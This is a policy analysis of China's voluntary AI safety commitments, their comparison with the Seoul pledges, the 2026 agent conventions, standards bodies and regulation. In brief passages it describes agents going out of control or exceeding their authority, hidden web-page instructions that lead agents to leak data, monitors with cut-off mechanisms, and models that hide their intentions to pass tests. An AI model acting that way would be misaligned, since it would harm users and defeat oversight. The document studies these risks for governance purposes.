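The 17 signatories do not include Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, or Baichuan, whose model CAICT had tested that April. They do include companies for which large language models are at most part of the business, such as the face-recognition company Megvii and the telecoms operators. The text therefore had to suit these companies as well as model developers such as DeepSeek.

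### What they promised

In the preamble, the signatories describe the pledge as self-regulation and say that high-level safety will support high-quality development, a stock phrase in Chinese policy. They accept oversight by "all stakeholders", but name no body to carry it out and set no deadline or penalty. Their six commitments are, in substance:

1. Safety teams. Each company names a leader responsible for AI safety and security and sets up specialist teams. It sets "realistic" baselines for risk, takes appropriate precautions when it releases open-source models, and manages risk from development through deployment.
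2. Testing. Expert testers red-team each model before the company releases or updates it. For large models, companies give priority to understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
3. Data security. Companies look for poisoned training data and deal with it quickly. They encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and stop models from revealing business secrets or private information.
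4. Infrastructure security. Companies monitor the software and hardware that run their AI systems, carry out regular penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and prepare for emergencies.
5. Transparency. Companies disclose how they govern safety and what a model can do, where it applies and where it falls short. They warn the public of potential risks in model documentation or service agreements.
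6. Research on frontier safety. Companies assess the risks of new applications, publish what they find and develop AI that helps with social problems.

The first four commitments mostly concern management, testing and ordinary cybersecurity, and a well-run software company would already do much of this. Detecting poisoned data in a very large training set, however, is still a research problem. The second commitment also mixes safety with quality, because its stated purpose is to improve a model's "performance, safety, and reliability". It clearly covers a hospital chatbot that gives wrong doses, but its list of priorities does not include help with weapons or cyberattacks.

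In the sixth commitment, signatories promise to "vigorously advance frontier safety and security research" and to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents based on large models and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines. These were sensible subjects to choose in December 2024, more than a year before OpenClaw led Chinese officials to worry about agents.

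In the sixth commitment, "frontier" refers to new areas of application, whereas in English-language writing on AI safety it usually refers to the most capable models. A company could therefore satisfy the commitment by studying whether a warehouse robot stops when someone steps in front of it. "Uncontrollable elements" could cover both an agent that evades its operators and a robot arm with a faulty sensor.

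The commitment also specifies no budget, number of researchers or method. A company that already tests its agents could count its existing tests as frontier research. The promise to publish is more useful because outsiders can look for the publications.

### How the pledge compares with Seoul

The table compares the Chinese commitments with those that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The table follows the order of the Chinese text and ends with subjects found only in the Seoul commitments.

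| Subject | Chinese commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (I) | A named leader and specialist teams | Assigned roles with sufficient resources, under regular review | Close |
| Risk assessment (I) | Throughout development and deployment | Across the life cycle, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training | Close |
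| Limits on risk (I) | "Realistic" baselines, with no stated consequence | Thresholds for intolerable risk, and no development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep the risk below them | Weak |
| Open-source releases (I) | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific promise | Chinese text only |
| Testing (II) | Red teaming before release or update, with priority for five sectors | Internal and external red teaming for severe and novel threats | Partial |
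| Data (III) | Poisoning, encryption and access control | No specific promise | Chinese text only |
| Infrastructure (IV) | Monitoring, penetration tests and emergency plans | Protection of unreleased model weights, and incentives for outsiders to report flaws | Partial |
| Transparency (V) | Safety measures, capabilities, uses, limitations and risks | Capabilities, limitations and uses, plus a published safety framework | Close, without the framework |
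| Research (VI) | Risks of new applications, such as agents and embodied AI | Societal risks of frontier models, and continual investment in assessing and reducing severe risks | Partial |
| Social benefit (VI) | AI that helps with society's most pressing problems | AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges | Very close |
| Outside evaluators | Nothing | Companies consider outside test results and explain what part outsiders play | Seoul text only |
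| Sharing information | Nothing beyond public disclosure | Work towards sharing, with more detail for trusted bodies, including home governments | Seoul text only |
| AI-made sound and images | Nothing | Tools that help users recognise them | Seoul text only |

The transparency clauses are similarly worded. Chinese signatories promise information on a model's "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations", and Seoul signatories promise to report "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded from such parallels that the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text (*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). This is plausible, though a translator who had the Seoul text to hand could have made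 the Chinese text look closer to it in English than it is in the original.

Singer also found the Chinese pledge more thorough on data and infrastructure, and pointed to its line on open-source releases. Several signatories, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the weights of their models. For them, the Seoul promise to protect unreleased weights stops mattering once a model is released, so what they check beforehand matters more. The Chinese text touches on those checks, but the "appropriate" measures it calls for could mean almost anything.

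The biggest gap concerns when a company would stop developing or deploying a model. Seoul signatories promise to define in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable, assess how close a model comes to that level, add safeguards and assess the remaining risk. If they cannot bring the risk below the threshold, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

Suppose a developer finds before launch that its new model gives a beginner substantial help with making a chemical weapon, and that users can easily bypass its safeguards. If the company had set a threshold for chemical weapons under the Seoul commitments, it would have to hold the model back. Under the Chinese commitments, its safety team would record the risk, choose measures against it and warn the public in the documentation. A responsible company would still hold the model back, but it could launch without breaking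 the Chinese commitments.

The Chinese "baselines" could serve as thresholds, but the text does not require companies to use them that way. In the Chinese version, the baselines are to "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求), which each company judges for itself. Seoul signatories also write their own thresholds and could set them conveniently high, but they must explain how they chose them and give examples of intolerable risks, so critics can challenge their choices.

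### Why it has no stopping point

Singer suggests an economic and political reason for the missing thresholds. China wants AI to strengthen its economy, and the government was trying to show that it welcomed the technology after its damaging crackdown on technology companies during the Covid years. Red lines, or limits that a company must never cross, could have looked too restrictive at such a time. Singer offers this as a possibility and cites no one who drafted the text. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) does not discuss the missing thresholds, but similarly argues that Chinese policy as a whole puts development and growth ahead of frontier safety.

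The drafters knew about the idea of a stopping rule. In its risk report of the same month, CAICT had already advised delaying or cancelling some deployments. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT asked signatories in early 2025 how they were carrying out the pledge, it referred them to the risk frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which use thresholds. CAICT was willing to recommend a stopping rule, but either failed to get companies to promise one or did not try.

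The alliance's membership offers a simpler explanation. A threshold for catastrophic misuse is barely relevant to a phone network that mostly runs other companies' models, and an alliance that needs many signatures will tend to drop whatever some members find irrelevant or burdensome. Chinese companies also had more reason than American ones to be careful about what they signed. Singer notes that MIIT's backing gives the pledge particular weight, and that an alliance pledge of 2019 and 2020 had foreshadowed regulation. A company might therefore expect a voluntary threshold to become compulsory.

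Neither explanation assumes a general Chinese objection to thresholds. AI Frontiers reports that CnAISDA's founding document provides for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. The same month, Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun, joined scientists from China and abroad in calling for red lines that others could verify. StepFun did not sign the industry pledge.

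Chinese companies also had the chance to accept thresholds in Seoul. Singer reports that the organisers approached them before the summit, and that their absence was not necessarily due to lack of interest. He expected the domestic pledge to make it easier for them to join later, because China often launches its own version of an idea shortly before accepting the international one. In 2023, for example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit.

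Later events proved him only partly right. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory at the summit in May 2024 and still the only one Singer counted on 28 January 2025. On 7 February, just before the Paris summit, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that 01.AI had joined. Concordia AI's newsletter on the first quarter of 2025 reported three Chinese signatories, without naming them. The counts differ mainly because they were made at different times. Even on the highest count, at least 14 of the 17 companies behind the Chinese pledge had not signed the Seoul commitments by then.

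The Seoul commitments are the more demanding of the two, but signing them did not ensure compliance. AI Frontiers wrote later in 2025 that compliance was patchy worldwide and that no Chinese signatory had yet done what it promised in Seoul.

### The revision of July 2025

CAICT issued a revised text, the *China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, on 26 July 2025 at a session organised by CnAISDA at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The technology site IT之家 reported four days later that Yu Xiaohui presented it with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

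The first five commitments stayed the same in substance. CAICT rewrote the sixth and added a seventh, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference. The main changes to the research commitment were these:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks | Assess risks and prevent them |
| Kind of risk | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" | Abuse of AI systems |
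| Where | New applications, with agents and embodied AI as examples | "Frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios", with no examples |
| Results | Publish them | Publish them |

Concordia AI judged that the new version put slightly more weight on frontier safety but did not define the risks it meant. The new title supports this reading, as it adds the prevention of risks in frontier fields. But CAICT also removed "uncontrollable elements", the only phrase in the research commitment that could refer to the important frontier risk of a system acting against its operators' wishes. The remaining wording covered only misuse, in which a person does harm with a system that works as intended.

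At the same session, Yu warned that advanced AI could be misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "high-risk scenarios" may well be CAICT's cautious way of referring to them. But on its own, the July text gives research directors less guidance than the December text, which named two technologies to study. It leaves companies to decide which fields and scenarios count.

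In the new seventh commitment, on international exchange, signatories promise to take part in global discussions on AI governance and to share experience and good practice in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training to narrow the gap between those who can use AI and those who cannot. The new commitment brings the pledge a little closer to the Seoul promise to work towards sharing information, but it adds no new research topic.

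CAICT also changed the English wording more than the Chinese. Both versions use *anquan* in their Chinese titles, but in the English title "Safety" became "Security and Safety". In the July 2025 preamble, self-discipline earns the trust of "society" in the Chinese text and of "the international community" in the English. The English version was evidently meant in part for foreign governments and institutes, which fits CnAISDA's role of speaking for China abroad.

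### Whether DeepSeek left

Accounts conflict about which companies backed the July text. AI Frontiers wrote that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. Concordia AI reported that a new CAICT and AIIA website showed five new signatories joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The five were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin.

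Concordia AI's account is better supported because it describes the organisers' own list. The wording of the framework may explain the confusion. In the December 2024 preamble, "we" referred to the companies named after the text, but in July 2025 it referred to the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks. The July text has no list of companies, so DeepSeek and every other company are absent from it.

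It is still unclear whether the original signatories agreed to the changes. The new website presented 43 practices for carrying out six commitments, although the revised text has seven, which suggests that the companies' promises still referred to the December version. According to China Daily, the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, also attributed the commitments to 17 companies, not 22. On this evidence, DeepSeek remained a signatory of the December text, and nothing shows that it or any other original signatory separately signed the revised one.

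The five new signatories broadened the pledge, but Moonshot AI, Baichuan and StepFun, which develop leading models, still had not signed. Phone makers and security companies can do useful work on the safety of devices and networks. A promise of frontier research would have mattered more from the three model developers.

### New pledges on agents in 2026

The research commitment stopped mentioning agents in July 2025, but in early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate AI agent safety commitments under the alliance's leadership. AI Safety in China mentions these commitments without giving their text or naming the companies, so it is unclear how many of the 13 had signed in 2024 or whether they promised any research.

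The pledge came at about the same time as MIIT's first warning about OpenClaw. AI Safety in China treats the pledge as part of the alliance's work on agents from before OpenClaw spread. The alliance had apparently decided that agents needed their own commitments before they became a public issue.

Two more agent pledges followed, whose names and contents are better known. At a China Internet Conference forum on 13 July, 31 companies were the first to sign a self-discipline convention on protecting personal information in agents. They included Tencent, Baidu, the delivery company Meituan and LinkSure (连尚集团), according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). Wei Ran, CAICT's chief engineer, told the audience that the convention requires companies to control risks at every step as they collect, store and process data. Wei's role shows that CAICT was closely involved, but not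 that it wrote the text. The article highlights LinkSure and quotes its chief executive, so it reads partly as publicity.

The third pledge, a broader one, is a self-discipline convention on the development of agents, which CAICT and 19 other organisations issued on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The others included Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Baidu, Ant Group, Volcano Engine and Douyin, ByteDance's short-video company, according to IT之家's *华为、阿里、腾讯、小米、百度、火山引擎等 20 家单位共同起草发布《智能体发展自律公约》*. All of these companies except Xiaomi and Douyin had also signed the 2024 commitments.

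This time government policy came before the companies' voluntary promises. On 8 May 2026 the CAC and other departments published a policy document on agents, as Mondaq's legal commentary *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* explains. CAICT described the November convention as a way of carrying out that document's call for stronger industry self-discipline.

The convention has eight measures, and safety is the main subject of only one or two. Others deal with trust between agents, the infrastructure and interfaces that let agents from different companies work together, and the spread of agents through industry. On safety, the founders promise to develop technical systems to assess risks in advance, monitor agents in operation, control their behaviour, and cut them off when something goes wrong. The aim is to stop agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or going out of control,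 according to *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) in the Singaporean newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* (联合早报).

The section on users goes further than any part of the 2024 pledge in protecting people from the system itself. The founders promise to leave the final say on important matters to the user. They also promise to prevent agents from manipulating how users think or telling them what they want to hear ("excessive accommodation"), with extra protection for children and older people.

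The cut-off is the closest thing to a stopping rule in the Chinese pledges whose contents are known. The Chinese term, *rongduan* (熔断), comes from the melting of an electrical fuse. A monitoring program would compare each of an agent's actions with preset limits and suspend the agent when it crosses one, for example if a shopping assistant tried to open a company's payroll files. The cut-off halts an agent that is already running, whereas a Seoul threshold would prevent the release of a dangerous model.

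Developers can build a simple cut-off with existing tools, because a list of forbidden actions is easy to check. Tencent vice-president Zhu Dianjun told Science and Technology Daily that the company's system already blocks high-risk operations automatically and records every tool an agent uses. It is much harder to catch an agent that does harm through a series of permitted steps, such as reading a contact list, writing a message and sending it to everyone. To recognise that as abnormal, the monitor has to work out what the agent is trying to achieve. If the founders take the promise seriously, they would need to research this problem.

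The wording on suppliers is softer. The founders will "strive" to make sure models, plug-ins and skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities) come from reliable sources. They will also share information about risks and handle incidents together. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told the newspaper that connections between agents from different companies were still in technical trials, so the companies have had little chance to test these arrangements.

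The founders say they will accept supervision by industry organisations and the public. CAICT is itself a founder, so if it checks whether the others keep the commitments, it will be judging its partners on a text it helped to write.

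## How alliance documents turn into standards and regulation

The alliance cannot enforce its pledges, but companies may take them more seriously if they expect regulators to turn them into law. Singer argued this in January 2025, citing alliance working groups that CAICT officials led in 2019 and 2020. The groups made recommendations and drew up an industry self-discipline pledge. In his account, their recommendations became the foundation of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. It is easy to check that the alliance's work came before the rules, but much harder to establish whether regulators used it.

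### The committee of 2019 and the rules that followed

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traced the origins of the two rules using state media, company reports and conversations with people who had advised on the drafting. He found that in early 2019 CAC asked the alliance to create a Cyberspace Technical Committee, which CAICT led in partnership with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The committee worked on deepfakes, tools for detecting illegal content, and recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user of a news or shopping app sees.

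For recommendation algorithms, the committee drafted a self-discipline pledge and technical requirements for news and finance apps. By 2020 the alliance was offering companies a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation systems based on those requirements. For deepfakes, it asked companies to submit descriptions of software that makes or detects them, and began drafting methods for evaluating the detectors.

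| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, runs three articles attacking recommendation algorithms |
| April 2018 | CAC orders app stores to block downloads of the news app Toutiao for three weeks |
| Early 2019 | CAC asks the alliance to set up the committee |
| 31 May 2019 | The alliance publishes a draft pledge on AI in general |
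| November and December 2019 | CAC issues rules on online audio and video, then on online content |
| May 2020 | Tencent's research institute promotes the term "deep synthesis" |
| September 2020 | A magazine exposé on food-delivery workers causes a public outcry |
| December 2020 | The Party's Central Committee lists recommendation algorithms and deepfakes as subjects for legislation |
| 27 August 2021 | CAC publishes draft rules on recommendation algorithms |
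| 31 December 2021 | CAC, MIIT and two other agencies sign the final rules, in force from 1 March 2022 |
| 28 January 2022 | CAC publishes draft rules on deep synthesis |
| 25 November 2022 | CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security sign the final rules, in force from 10 January 2023 |

Singer is right about the order, since the committee started work more than two years before CAC published the first of these drafts. But CAC commissioned the committee, and it had already punished Toutiao when the committee started. A company that noticed the committee in 2019 would have learned what CAC was already worried about.

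### What the texts share

The alliance produced two pledges in this period, and Singer's description could fit either. The general pledge of May 2019, which DigiChina translated in full, has 18 articles and mentions neither recommendation algorithms nor deepfakes. The committee's pledge covered only recommendation algorithms. Sheehan reports that in it the companies promised to protect user data, respect users' right to choose and "spread a positive and healthy online culture".

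All three promises have counterparts in the final rules on recommendation algorithms, also translated by DigiChina. Article 7 requires companies to have systems for protecting data and personal information. Article 17 requires them to let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags the algorithm has attached to them. Article 6 requires companies to uphold mainstream values and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The rules on user choice are much more specific than the pledge. If a company refuses to correct a breach of Article 17, regulators can suspend the service's updates and fine the company up to 100,000 yuan.

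CAC had used similar language in its own rules of December 2019, which weakens the resemblance as evidence. In those rules, it told platforms to "actively present" positive information and to respect users' right to make selections, without explaining that right. The committee was drafting its pledge at about the same time, under CAC's supervision, so either text could have drawn on the other, or both could reflect what CAC wanted.

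The general pledge matches the rules less closely. Signatories commit to ethics reviews, which Article 7 also requires. They also commit to repeated testing to keep algorithms from discriminating by race, gender, age or religion, whereas CAC removed the draft rules' wording against "discriminatory or biased user tags" from the final version.

The general pledge had a clearer influence on CAICT's own work. The five principles in its second chapter reappear, in the same order and with slightly different wording, as the five characteristics in the white paper that CAICT and JD published in 2021. Both documents also recommend insurance against the risks of AI. The pledge is older than the Deloitte framework that Sheehan found so similar, so CAICT most likely reworked a text that the alliance already had. In this case, an alliance document turned into another voluntary document rather than a standard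 or regulation.

### Influence or only sequence

Sheehan's findings support Singer's account of the order of events more than the claim of influence. He says the committee gave CAC a chance to learn about the technologies and try out possible measures, and gave outsiders a "preview" of regulation. He calls the pledges, standards and certificates a rough sketch of the later rules on recommendation algorithms, but he does not show that CAC copied the committee's text.

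Sheehan has better evidence for the origins of other parts of the rules. The rules on recommendation algorithms protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, and advisers involved in the drafting told him that this protection was a response to the exposé on delivery workers in the magazine *Renwu*. The ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices appeared only in the final version, after the market regulator had become a co-signatory. Nobody has given comparable testimony about the committee.

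Even less of the deepfake rules can be traced to the committee. The committee concentrated on detecting fakes, whereas the rules mainly require providers to label what their software generates, review users' requests and remind users to get consent before altering someone's face or voice. CAC had already required labels in November 2019. The most visible outside contribution came from Tencent, whose research institute argued in May 2020 that "deepfake" was an unscientific term that stigmatised a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in Chinese state media. CAC used it in the title of the rules 20 months later.

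Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the rules, and Tencent may have regretted the result, because the wider term also brought AI-generated text and image editing under them. Still, Tencent was a vice-chair of the alliance and also published its own argument, so a large company does not need the alliance to influence regulation.

CAC may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to draft parts of it. CAICT staff may well have been among them. At most, the record shows that the committee helped CAC learn what platforms could reasonably do, which may have made the provisions on user choice more practical.

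The precedent is also an imperfect guide to whether the December 2024 commitments will become law. CAC commissioned the 2019 committee and then wrote the rules itself. CAICT and the alliance launched the 2024 commitments with the backing of MIIT, which does not lead on generative AI, and there is no sign that CAC asked for them. Shi Lin's role in both periods does favour Singer's view. The CAICT director led the 2019 committee and later became head of the safety and security committee that the alliance founded in September 2023, whose remit includes supporting policy.

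### CAICT's seats on the standards committees

Alliance documents can also reach companies through technical standards. An association can publish its own standard, a ministry can issue one for its industry, and national committees draft standards for the whole country. Most of these standards, like TC260's documents, are voluntary until a regulator uses them to judge a product.

MIIT and CAC both help plan China's AI standards. CSET's translation of the government's 2024 guide to AI standards, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, lists MIIT and the central cyberspace office (CAC's Party name) among the guide's authors.

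CAICT's closest connection is to MIIT's own AI standards committee, which the ministry set up in December 2024 with a working group on safety and governance. The alliance works with this committee. According to Concordia AI, the committee published a draft plan in March 2025 for standards on subjects such as data security, interpretability, risk classification and agent safety, to be finished in two to three years. SESEC reports that MIIT added a separate committee for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence on 26 December 2025. These committees write industry standards, which rank below national ones.

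CAICT gained a more prominent seat on 20 March 2026, when TC260 created WG9, its working group on AI safety. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as chair and Wei Kai of CAICT as one of four vice-chairs. The other three come from the national cybersecurity emergency team (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and a state centre for evaluating the security of information technology. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, is a member of WG9.

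Wei's position gives CAICT a voice in drafting the standards that matter most to chatbot developers, but he sits beside three security specialists who are likely to care more about attacks and data leaks than about product quality. Two weeks after TC260 announced the group, it published six priorities for 2026:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature a company's AI security is
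- services that imitate human interaction
- agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

CAICT had worked on most of the items on the list for years and had proposed a grading system in 2022. This does not establish that the list came from CAICT, since TC260 was already developing standards on agents and guardrails, and the working group had met only once.

### Following the work on agents

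Agents are the best case for tracing how an alliance document moves towards a standard, because the alliance started work on them early. It had produced industry standards on agents and collected safety commitments from 13 companies before OpenClaw became a national concern. AI Safety in China reported that by April 2026 Chinese standards bodies were drafting an industry standard on the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools, and a national standard for an agent security framework.

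TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents, which Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) summarises. TC260 identified 11 threats, organised around how an agent perceives, plans, remembers and acts. Most are practical dangers such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. TC260 also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in a running system, and proposed eight new standards, six of them for the next one to two years, with the security framework first.

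In spring 2026 the national standard was still a draft, and there is no public evidence that TC260 took any wording from the alliance's commitments or standards. Chinese standards normally name the organisations and people who drafted them, so the published framework should show whether CAICT took part. Comparing the framework with the alliance's own documents will be more informative. An unusual test or category that appears in both would be hard to explain by coincidence, whereas a list of permitted tools for each agent could have come from any competent security engineer.

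The certificate for news recommendation systems is the only alliance draft to have completed its path, and it shows how far such a draft can go without a regulator. The committee wrote technical requirements, and the alliance turned them into a paid or unpaid service that companies could use in their marketing. The final rules do not mention the certificate. According to Sheehan, this kind of certificate does not give a company full legal protection, but it does show where regulation is heading and helps sell the product to government buyers.

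Associations also write standards after the law is in place. The final rules on recommendation algorithms encourage industry bodies to produce standards and supervise their members. Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (2025) took effect on 24 December 2025, almost four years after the agencies signed the rules. The same association, not the AIIA, ran the July 2026 pledge on personal data in agents, as TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reports under a slightly different English name. CAICT's work also often follows policy. Its announcement of the 2026 assessments of marketing and customer service platforms cites the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 and a more recent official document on agents.

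### OpenClaw and the cloud providers

OpenClaw's sudden popularity in early 2026 tested how much of this work the authorities would use when they had to act quickly. MIIT issued the first warning on 5 February. In mid-March CNCERT warned of four dangers: hidden instructions in web pages that make the agent leak data, misunderstanding of what the user wants, malicious plug-ins, and known software flaws. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's lobster mascot, which drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

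After the warnings, CNCERT wrote separate guidance for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers the software from installation to removal, including the choice of a cloud service to run it on.

According to AI Safety in China, the alliance aimed its security tests and its collection of good practice at cloud providers. This was sensible because OpenClaw is open-source and anyone can install it, so there was no Chinese developer to sign a pledge or submit it for testing. Many customers run the agent on computers rented from cloud companies, which can isolate it from other data, restrict what it may do by default and install updates. Several of these companies, including Huawei Cloud and Baidu's cloud business, already work with CAICT and the alliance.

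Working through cloud providers does not help people who run the agent on their own computers, where it can read their files directly. CNCERT and the security ministry could reach those users through public warnings, which the alliance was not in a position to issue. No results from the alliance's work had been publicly reported by April, so it is unclear whether any provider changed its settings. The alliance did useful work where its members had control, while government agencies set the terms. Its earlier agent commitments may have helped it move quickly, but there is no sign that the agencies relied on them.

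### The rules CAICT does not control

A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to meet CAC's requirements before it considers the alliance's. In July 2023 CAC and other regulators issued interim measures on generative AI that kept two duties from earlier rules. The company must file details of its algorithm in a government registry and assess its own security. The registry began as a record of algorithms already in use. The rules on recommendation algorithms gave companies ten working days after launch to file, and the authorities were supposed to accept any complete application within 30 working days.

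In practice the registry became something close to a licence for generative AI. Sheehan reports that regulators accepted a registration only once they were satisfied that the model was safe, which they judged at first through informal exchanges with each company. In October 2023 TC260 published a draft with specific tests for a model to pass before registration. Under the draft, objectionable material had to make up less than 4 per cent of each training dataset, and more than 90 per cent of the model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. TC260 has since issued final requirements and a national standard.

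Tests like these direct a company's safety work in a way CAICT's voluntary benchmark cannot, because failing them can keep a product off the market. They push developers to clean training data and build classifiers that recognise forbidden answers. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse sensitive questions, which gives developers some reason to teach it to answer them acceptably. But companies gain nothing under the tests by exceeding the pass mark. The thresholds also concern content, so a model that hides its intentions could pass all of them.

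Regulators change their demands in response to what companies can manage. Carnegie Endowment (2023) described the 2023 draft's requirement that training data and outputs be "true and accurate" as potentially impossible for a chatbot to meet. CAC also softened its rules on AI companions between the December 2025 draft and the final version of April 2026. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk cases, such as when a user talks of suicide. The final version replaced this with "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. However, CAC tightened the protection of children and banned virtual partners for minors. Companies therefore have to find out which users are children and which are in danger. Doing that reliably is a research problem that did not come from any alliance pledge.

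TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework has no such legal force, but it shapes the standards that follow. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan for carrying out version 1.0, covering 24 existing and future standards. The plan set aside loss of control, alignment, testing and guardrails, among other subjects, for new standards. These subjects are closer to frontier safety than anything CAICT had asked companies to do at the time. By April 2026, TC260 had not updated the plan to match version 2.0, so companies had a newer list of risks without a matching list of standards. Concordia AI reported on 23 September 2026 that TC260 had released version 3.0 that month, a year after version 2.0.

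Unlike CAC's rules, MIIT's ethics review measures of April 2026 apply to research projects as well as finished products. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, and high-risk projects need an additional review by experts. The draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministry and its nine co-issuers removed that exception. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers are to consider human well-being, fairness and justice, whether the system is controllable and trustworthy, and matters such as how developers select training data.

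CAICT has its best opportunity here, because MIIT's measures leave much of the practical detail to others. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write supporting standards on how to assess ethical risk, run a committee and train reviewers. CAICT is also considering a service centre that would carry out reviews for organisations that want to outsource them. If both plans go ahead, CAICT will help write the standards for reviews and also sell or provide the reviews. To limit conflicts of interest, the measures bar the same centre from carrying out both the initial and the expert review of a project, but they do not stop an organisation from carrying out reviews under standards it helped write.

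A review can stop a dangerous project or make a team add safeguards, but it cannot make a company start a safety project that nobody has proposed. Still, a company that expects reviewers to ask whether a system is controllable has a reason to study the question beforehand. The measures' effect on research will depend on whether CAICT's standards require evidence, such as tests of how a model responds to shutdown attempts, or only a completed form.

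## What companies have disclosed and researched

Companies that signed the AI Safety Commitments have reported some of their safety work to CAICT and published some of it themselves. A few have also written research papers or reports with CAICT. Companies that did not sign have done similar work, which helps in judging how much of the signatories' work resulted from the pledge.

### What signatories told CAICT

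In early 2025 CAICT asked the signatories how they were carrying out the pledge and gave them until 15 March to reply, less than 12 weeks after the signing. According to Concordia AI, CAICT asked how each company had organised its safety team and which data sets it used to evaluate models. CAICT also encouraged companies to share their methods for assessing risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

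CAICT wanted to compile good practice for other companies to follow, not to check compliance, so it had little reason to publish what each company had done. The replies led to 43 short summaries of common practices, which CAICT and the alliance put on a new website in July 2025. The summaries cover the six original commitments, but Concordia AI called them relatively generic and found no detailed information in them about individual companies. Covering each of the 17 original signatories under each commitment would take at least 102 entries.

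In an invented example, the generic summary "Companies ask experts to attack a model before release" only restates the pledge, while "Twelve testers attacked this model for three weeks and obtained working malware in 8 per cent of attempts" would let a reader judge the effort and compare the model with the next one. CAICT may hold unpublished details of the second kind. Companies and CAICT have a fair reason to keep their test questions private, but that reason doesn't apply to the structure of a safety team.

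Signatories' statements on their own websites are about as general. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* lists the main ones. DeepSeek says it runs safety assessments and red-team tests throughout development and adds safety data to training. Alibaba has principles for its Qwen models, including reliability, privacy and human oversight, and Tencent has a safety framework that covers data, algorithms and operations. In a public document on its training methods, DeepSeek says it wants to protect users' "right to know and control" and admits it can't fully prevent its models from producing false information.

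DeepSeek's advice on agents is more useful than the other statements, which list kinds of activity without giving results. DeepSeek advises customers to restrict an agent's permissions, isolate complex tasks and require human approval for important operations. Customers can follow this advice and check whether it works.

### Chinese SafetyQA: Alibaba's research with CAICT

CAICT has also worked with signatories on research. The best documented example is *Chinese SafetyQA* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a test of how much language models know about safety, presented at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. Nine of the 12 authors work for Alibaba, two for CAICT and one for Nanjing University. The corresponding author is from Alibaba, and Jing Huiyun of CAICT is one of five equal lead authors.

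The team worried about what it called safety hallucinations, in which a model gives a wrong answer about the law, government policy or ethics. It warned that they could lead to government penalties, bad publicity and lawsuits. These are mainly risks to the company that runs the model.

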